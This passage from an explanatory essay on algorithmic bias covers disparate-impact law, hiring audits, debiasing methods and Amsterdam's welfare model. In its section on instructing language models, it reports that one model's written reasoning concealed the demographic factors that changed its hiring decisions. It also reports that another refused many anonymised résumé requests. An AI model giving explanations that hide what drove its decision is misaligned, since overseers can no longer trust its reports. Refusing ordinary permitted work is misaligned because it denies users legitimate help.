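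Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. Suppose 100 people apply to 90 companies that will each hire one person. If all the companies use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on, until the bottom ten are left without a job. If every company has its own ranking, ten people are still left out, but not the same ten. If every company instead hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work under separate algorithms, but only because there would then be more jobs.

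They also deny that separate algorithms necessarily protect disadvantaged groups. Suppose one company ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The companies hire A and C, so B gets no job despite coming second in both rankings. A group can be shut out in the same way without ranking last on any list. Sharing one algorithm would be more dangerous if every available algorithm put some group last, and safer if none did. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for bias and correct.

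Given this reply, we cannot infer higher unemployment from the 4% figure. The reply does not refute the finding about screening, because the pymetrics threshold is a score of 0.5 regardless of the number of vacancies. Suppose the two employers in the earlier example have 100 applicants and ten vacancies each. They hire 20 people either way, but they choose from 75 people if they decide independently and from only 50 if they share a model.

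Hedden and Raghavan think that passing a screen is usually of little value to an applicant who doesn't get the job. They compare rejected applicants to sports teams that miss the playoffs, which still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. But a team starts each season afresh, whereas anyone who applied for a second job that used pymetrics within 330 days had their earlier results reused. They also argue that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics models used only gameplay, so nothing an applicant learned or achieved during those 330 days could change the result.

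Hedden and Raghavan's reply does not cover the findings on adverse impact, which would stand even if each of the 82 positions had used a different vendor. Hedden and Raghavan show that monoculture and separate algorithms are equally likely to exclude a particular group, on the premise that nobody knows which groups the algorithms favor. That premise does not hold at pymetrics, where 82 positions adversely affected Black applicants and only four adversely affected white applicants.

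That still doesn't show that Black applicants would do better if each employer chose its own method, since the 23 companies that Kline and colleagues identified discriminated without sharing one vendor. Hedden and Raghavan suggest studying what happens when employers move towards or away from a shared algorithm. Such a study would need data on who was hired and how long the others stayed out of work, which the pymetrics dataset lacks.

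## Do discrimination law and mandatory audits reach bias without intent?

For 82 of the positions pymetrics screened, Black applicants faced gaps large enough to invite legal scrutiny, although the models had no information about race. Whether such a gap can be unlawful depends on whether the law covers unintentional discrimination or only intentional discrimination.

In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. It doesn't require hostility, so it includes statistical discrimination based on accurate data. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. This is broader than systemic discrimination, because the people compared don't have to be equally qualified and the gap doesn't have to come from earlier discrimination.

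### Griggs and the three-step test

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The North Carolina company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. Employees without diplomas who already held such jobs performed satisfactorily. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that the law also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

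*Griggs* is an imperfect example of bias without intent. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test on the day Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel points this out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), where it argues for a much narrower rule.

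Congress added disparate impact to the text of Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

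The second step may protect many algorithms. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that an employer can often justify a practice by showing that it predicts job outcomes, which is what developers train models to do. The defense then depends largely on what the model predicts. The pymetrics models predicted resemblance to current employees, and an employer would still have to connect that resemblance to doing the job well.

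The third step suits algorithms better, because a developer can train several models and compare their accuracy and selection rates, though a rejected applicant usually can't do this without the employer's data.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law calls the equivalent wrong indirect discrimination, which Dutch and French equality bodies found in Meta's job advertisements. A neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live farther from work, this definition disadvantages them even if they do the job better in other ways. Punctuality is a legitimate aim, so a court would have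 to decide whether the company needed to give it so much weight.

The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to schools in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Psychological tests had helped place Roma children in special schools, and in Ostrava a Roma child was 27 times as likely as other children to attend one. The court found indirect discrimination without requiring proof of intent.

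Both systems protect listed characteristics such as race and sex. A model may disadvantage a group that no statute names, such as people who share an unusual pattern of purchases. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that most discrimination statutes would not apply if membership in the group did not correlate with a protected characteristic, even if the result was unfair.

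### Does liability for effects lead to quotas?

A model has no motives, so liability under a rule limited to intent depends on the motives of the people who built or used it. The makers of the health-cost algorithm could have answered that they chose cost because insurers record it. Under a rule about effects, liability depends on whether they had a good enough reason to keep cost as the target and whether a better target was available. Such a rule also gives companies a reason to look for disparities that nobody intended, and it can expose prejudice that an employer has hidden.

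The main objection to liability for effects alone is that employers can avoid lawsuits by balancing their numbers across racial groups. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so this liability pushes employers to decide by race. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court gave a similar reason for refusing to infer discrimination from the racial make-up of a workforce alone.

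Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take an employer's test.

| Invented figures | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Original test, plus ten people from B who failed | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Different test, equally good at predicting performance | 42 | 38 | 0.90 |

Critics fear that employers will respond by adding ten people because they belong to group B, which is itself disparate treatment. Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race since 1991. The third step of the legal analysis is supposed to lead employers to switch to a different test, but that works only if such a test exists and the employer can find it.

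The threat of disparate-impact lawsuits does put pressure on employers. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, because it feared such a suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost the suit. Employers therefore risk liability whether they use such results or discard them. But one case cannot show how often employers respond with quotas, and this ruling discourages them from doing so.

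Former leaders of US equal employment agencies dispute the claim that the two kinds of liability conflict. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they say that the Supreme Court has enforced both for many years, and that the Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined.

### The federal retreat since 2025

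In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). The Justice Department quotes the order's objection that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026. It treats disparate impact as a way to detect probable intent, not as a wrong in itself. An employer would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability. Few trained models would fail that test. The applicant would also have to prove that an alternative was equally effective, including in cost.

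On 8 December 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had asked for the opinion, approved a final rule rescinding its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). These guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. The commission also voted to stop collecting the data on workers' race and sex that it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*.

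Other agencies have made similar changes under different laws. The health department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money (KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)). In July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating unintentional harm to one group of students as discrimination (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact claims in August, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026)).

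None of this repeals the 1991 statute. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact suits (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). But courts may adopt the narrower reading. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court interpreted a voting-law rule about discriminatory effects to require a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants the same approach in employment law.

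For now, the change mostly affects who can bring a case. An agency can demand an employer's records before suing, but a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection.

### The Workday case

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

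The case tests whether a vendor can be liable as well as the employers who use its software. In 2024 the federal judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed it some of their applicant screening. In 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join his age claim, and in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

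Vendor liability would matter most where many employers use the same product, because someone rejected by 100 companies would otherwise need to bring 100 cases, each with little evidence. Mobley must still identify a particular practice that caused the disparity, which is difficult when employers configure the same software differently.

### State laws

States can keep liability for discriminatory effects even if federal agencies stop enforcing it. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for them. Under California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, a company's efforts to test its software for bias are relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Workday, sued over AI bias, argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to the claims against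 it, a position the judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 to prevent harm before anyone sued. It required the developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact. Companies using these systems to make decisions about jobs, loans or housing would have had to assess them every year and offer people a way to appeal. In 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to revise the law. That December, President Trump signed an order that criticised Colorado's law by name and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

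### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates systems before they cause harm. It classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and education as high-risk. Their providers must examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to do so under strict conditions. This helps because a company that never records ethnicity cannot easily check whether other features act as proxies for it. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also address feedback loops.

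These duties cover more of the causes of bias than a comparison of selection rates does. But the Act doesn't say which fairness criterion a system must meet or how large a gap is acceptable, so two providers could examine similar data and reach different conclusions. The duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026 but have reportedly been delayed to December 2027. Until then, people can rely on existing equality law, as complainants did in the Dutch case about Meta's job advertisements.

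### What New York City's audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law requiring audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, the city has enforced its ban on using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from the selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

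An impact ratio based on the median score can be a poor guide to an employer's decisions. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups receive scores, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 90 of them come from group A, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

The city's rules also let an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Combining data can hide a large gap at one small employer, as it hid the gaps at individual pymetrics positions.

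The calculation excludes applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Bommasani and colleagues found that 52% of applicants at pymetrics had no recorded gender. An auditor may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law requires no figures for age or disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley is suing. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer may still face a lawsuit under other laws.

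### Who decides whether the law applies?

New York City's Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiter weighs the score equally with a résumé may therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

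For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that published no audit might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool fell outside the law's definition.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported weak enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. Applicants also have little basis for complaining, since they rarely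 know how much weight an employer gave a score.

### Which causes of bias could the audit reveal?

Even a well-enforced audit of selection rates would detect some mechanisms better than others.

| Source of bias | What the required ratios could reveal |
|---|---|
| Past prejudice in the labels, or proxies for race or sex | A gap in selection, but not its cause |
| A badly chosen target | A gap in selection, but not whether the target measures merit |
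| Less accurate scores for one group | Nothing if selection rates are equal |
| Advertisements that reach few women | Nothing about women who never applied |
| Feedback from earlier decisions | Possibly a trend, if auditors repeat the same calculation for years |
| Rejection of the same person by many employers | Nothing, because the audit does not follow individuals |

Unlike a name-swapping audit, selection rates can reveal a gap caused by systemic discrimination, because they are based on real applicants. But equal rates do not show that the tool chose the right people from either group.

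To find unequal error rates, an auditor would need to know how well people performed after they were hired, and would still not know how rejected applicants would have performed. To find repeated rejection, the auditor would need records that link one person's applications across employers. Vendors hold such records, but Local Law 144 does not require them to share the data. Bommasani and colleagues urge policymakers to create ways for independent researchers to get access.

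## What reduces this kind of bias, and at what cost?

A remedy works only if it addresses the cause. The hospital algorithm that predicted spending needed a different target, and lenders need to collect more information about people with thin credit files. Most technical methods suit a narrower situation, in which the target and the records are acceptable but the model still produces a gap between groups.

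### Changing the data, the training or the threshold

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose a city investigated 500 benefit claims from each of two groups and found errors in 200 claims from group A and 300 from group B. To make errors equally common in both groups, the city weights the claims so that each group has the equivalent of 250 claims with errors and 250 without.

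| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 200, weight 1.25 | 300, weight 0.83 |
| Claims without errors | 300, weight 0.83 | 200, weight 1.25 |

In the weighted data, group membership no longer predicts errors, so proxies for it are less useful to a model. This helps if investigators had judged group B too harshly, but if group B really makes more errors, the model learns something false.

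Developers can instead add a penalty to the objective, so that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ, the weight given to the gap. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 20 percentage points, while another has an error rate of 11% and a gap of 8 points. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 11 and 11.4, so training yields the first model. If λ is 0.1, they are 12 and 11.8, so it yields the second.

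A model trained to reduce disparities between groups may rely on proxies if it cannot use group membership directly. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley give an example in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018). Their hiring model was meant to select more women but could not use applicants' sex, so it favoured applicants with long hair. This helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women.

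A third method keeps the model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a version of this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The bank in the first section could use it to refuse the same share of reliable applicants in each group.

| Invented figures | Reliable applicants refused, group A | Reliable applicants refused, group B | Expected profit |
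|---|---|---|---|
| Lend only to those who score 0.9 | 16% | 54% | $600,000 |
| Also lend to 419 of the 600 in group B who score 0.7 | 16% | 16% | $391,000 |
| Lend to everyone | 0% | 0% | $200,000 |

All 600 have the same score, so the bank has to choose the 419 by lottery. About 126 of those chosen would default, which may leave them worse off than if the bank had refused them. The bank would still refuse all 200 people in group A who score 0.7, which is direct discrimination and often illegal.

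Multicalibration means calibration for many overlapping groups at once. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a method for it in 2018. The developer lists the groups and looks for one in which members with a given score have the outcome at a rate noticeably different from that score. The developer then changes those members' scores to match the rate and searches again.

An earlier table had 600 borrowers who all scored two thirds, including 100 Black women who all repaid. This method would raise those women's scores to 1. Correcting an average error of d for a share m of the people lowers the mean squared error by md². Here the reduction is 1/6 × (1/3)² = 0.019. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the search must eventually stop.

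Multicalibration makes predictions more accurate, but it needs enough data on every group it covers and does not equalise error rates across groups. The benefit may also be small. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen et al., 2024) found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated for subgroups already.

Developers can also train for the worst-off group by repeatedly giving more weight to whichever group has the highest error. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The method failed on large networks that had memorised their training examples, because no group had any training error left to reduce. When the researchers also limited memorisation, accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average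 accuracy stayed high. None of these tasks involved deciding who gets a job or a loan. If one group's outcomes are harder to predict, the trade-off with accuracy described earlier remains.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Two models can each be right about 900 of 1,000 applicants but wrong about a different 100. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer with one accurate model can therefore almost certainly find another that is about as accurate but has a smaller disparity between groups. The main cost would be the work of searching for that second model.

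In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues retrained models thousands of times on public data about credit, jobs and mortgages, changing only random details of the training. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points from model to model, while accuracy usually varied by less than five.

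The benefit of training more models soon shrinks. If each retrained model is an independent draw, the chance that the next one beats the best of n earlier models is 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 61 after 60 models. By then, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, but each model used data on at most 3,000 people. Lenders often have data on hundreds of thousands, and Hays and colleagues expect retraining to make less difference with datasets that large.

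The small gap of a model chosen by such a search may also be due to chance. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every new applicant. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. Developers therefore need to check the chosen model on data not used in the search. In some of the paper's experiments, the smaller gap persisted on new data, sometimes with no loss of accuracy.

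Lenders have more experience than most companies in searching for fairer models. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists in US lending. Most of those who described their methods said they removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. A few companies built thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

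Many interviewees said that their companies would accept almost no loss of accuracy to reduce a disparity. One asked why a lender that lets a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would refuse a similar loss for this purpose. Many companies also withheld data on race from the people who build models, for fear of direct discrimination. Some developers learned that they had to change a model but did not see the analysis that would have shown them how.

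According to Black and colleagues, lenders did this work mainly because regulators regularly inspected them, and less because of lawsuits. The federal retreat described in the previous section has since weakened the incentive from inspections. The interviews do not show how much the searches reduced disparities.

### Instructing a language model or editing it

An employer that uses another company's language model usually cannot retrain it, but can tell it to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple tests. They then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the same instructions, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage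 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

Reading the models' explanations did not help detect the bias. In one test, changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Instructions also failed in a Japanese test. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 Japanese-format résumés under men's and women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The gap was 0.14 points when the models were told to disregard names and gender, which was not a statistically significant reduction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

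Removing the names eliminated almost the whole gap because the men's and women's résumés were then identical. Real résumés contain other clues to gender, such as a women's college. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder, so an employer would need to test this remedy before relying on it.

Editing changes what happens inside the model. As a model reads a résumé, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these for texts about Black people and texts about white people, and used the difference to define a direction associated with race. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

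edited activations = original activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If the average position is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, the edit moves every candidate to 2. The researchers did the same for sex. In realistic hiring tasks, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. Editing also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group.

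Editing lowered scores on a broad knowledge test, used to measure general ability, by 0.1 percentage points for one model and 3.7 for another. It also requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies that rent a model rarely have. The experiments compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women.

A model may still use group membership even when its hiring rates are equal across groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, but the internal signals that influenced those decisions differed. A new prompt might make such differences affect hiring decisions, as the company descriptions did.

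Both instructions and editing target direct discrimination, so neither addresses systemic discrimination.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model under unusually good conditions. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model with the city's help.

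Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city measured fairness by the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

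The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, as in the table above. Western and non-Western applicants became almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The gap in how often a flag was wrong also grew. This conflict between fairness criteria is expected when base rates differ.

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications from June to August 2023. The disparities returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations than before and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors.

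Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The reversal is harder to explain. Overcorrection might account for the gap by nationality, but the city had not reweighted by sex. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, and chance may have contributed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 160 of 800 women and 131 of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

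The project's staff wanted another year or so to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found the bias very difficult to justify. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The trial shows that a correction can succeed on past data and fail in use, but we can't tell from one city how often that happens.

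### Compared with human decision-makers

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters that going back was also a choice. A fair assessment of a model has to compare it with whoever would otherwise make the decision.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that bias is easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in a person. A manager may hide the reasons for a decision or not know them. An investigator can examine an algorithm's training data and target, change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes. The argument depends on developers keeping records and letting outsiders see them, as Amsterdam did and many companies do not.

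Some evidence suggests that algorithms could reduce disparities. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions using New York City records. Their algorithm could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. In either case, it could also have reduced racial disparities. But this was a simulation, and judges can override an algorithm's advice. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

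In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that banks made more US government-backed pandemic loans to Black-owned small businesses after automating their loan processing. Lenders bore no credit risk on these loans, so we can learn little from the result about automated predictions of who will repay.

The direction of hiring bias has changed as language models have developed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of résumés that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, about the same gap as Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points.

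*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared language models with human employers in earlier field experiments. The models in the table had been trained on human preferences, which is called alignment training.

| Positive decisions, compared with otherwise similar candidates | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
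| Black candidates, compared with white candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The models' gaps by race and disability were much smaller than those of human employers, but their preference for women was larger. The comparison is rough, because the models received profiles that stated race, sex and disability outright.

Alignment training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. It also made models at least three times as responsive to qualifications, which had barely affected their output before. Skipping the training would keep the gaps between groups smaller, but an employer would gain little from a model that treated groups more equally because it responded little to anything on a résumé.

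### Remedies outside the model

Not automating the decision avoids the risk that a single faulty model will judge everyone, but it keeps any bias in the existing process. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

Another approach is to give the people affected a say in what a system is for. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, which has 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. Their comments led the city to drop some features, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

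Consultation may therefore reveal objections to the goal that no fairness measure would detect. It is less clear how often consultation leads to fairer systems. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who do not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions. A right of appeal raised trust only slightly. This supports asking recipients directly, but the research measured trust, not the fairness of decisions.

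*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) argues for widening the routes to an opportunity. It builds on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. The paper discusses an imaginary society where only warriors prosper and everyone takes the same test at 16. Giving every child equal training would make the contest fairer, but a child with other talents would still have no way to succeed.

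In hiring, pluralism could mean letting applicants choose between a game, a work sample and an interview. Jain and colleagues argue for pluralism on philosophical grounds and do not test such a policy. Hedden and Raghavan's point about monoculture also applies, since different tests may change who gets a job without creating more jobs. Jain and colleagues partly answer this by calling for more kinds of valued work as well as more ways to qualify for it, but that is a task for society as a whole rather than a software company.

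If bias comes from many people following ordinary rules, blaming one programmer will not remove it. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice to medical AI. They note that in the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Such imbalances influence which diseases researchers build models for, and adjusting a finished model cannot correct them.

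Lin and Chen conclude that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it through collective action. Nobody has tested whether accepting this view reduces bias, and people can easily leave a shared duty to others. Young answered that people's duties vary with, among other things, their power to change the system and how much they benefit from it. By that standard, a vendor that screens applicants for 156 employers has a greater duty to act than any one of its customers.
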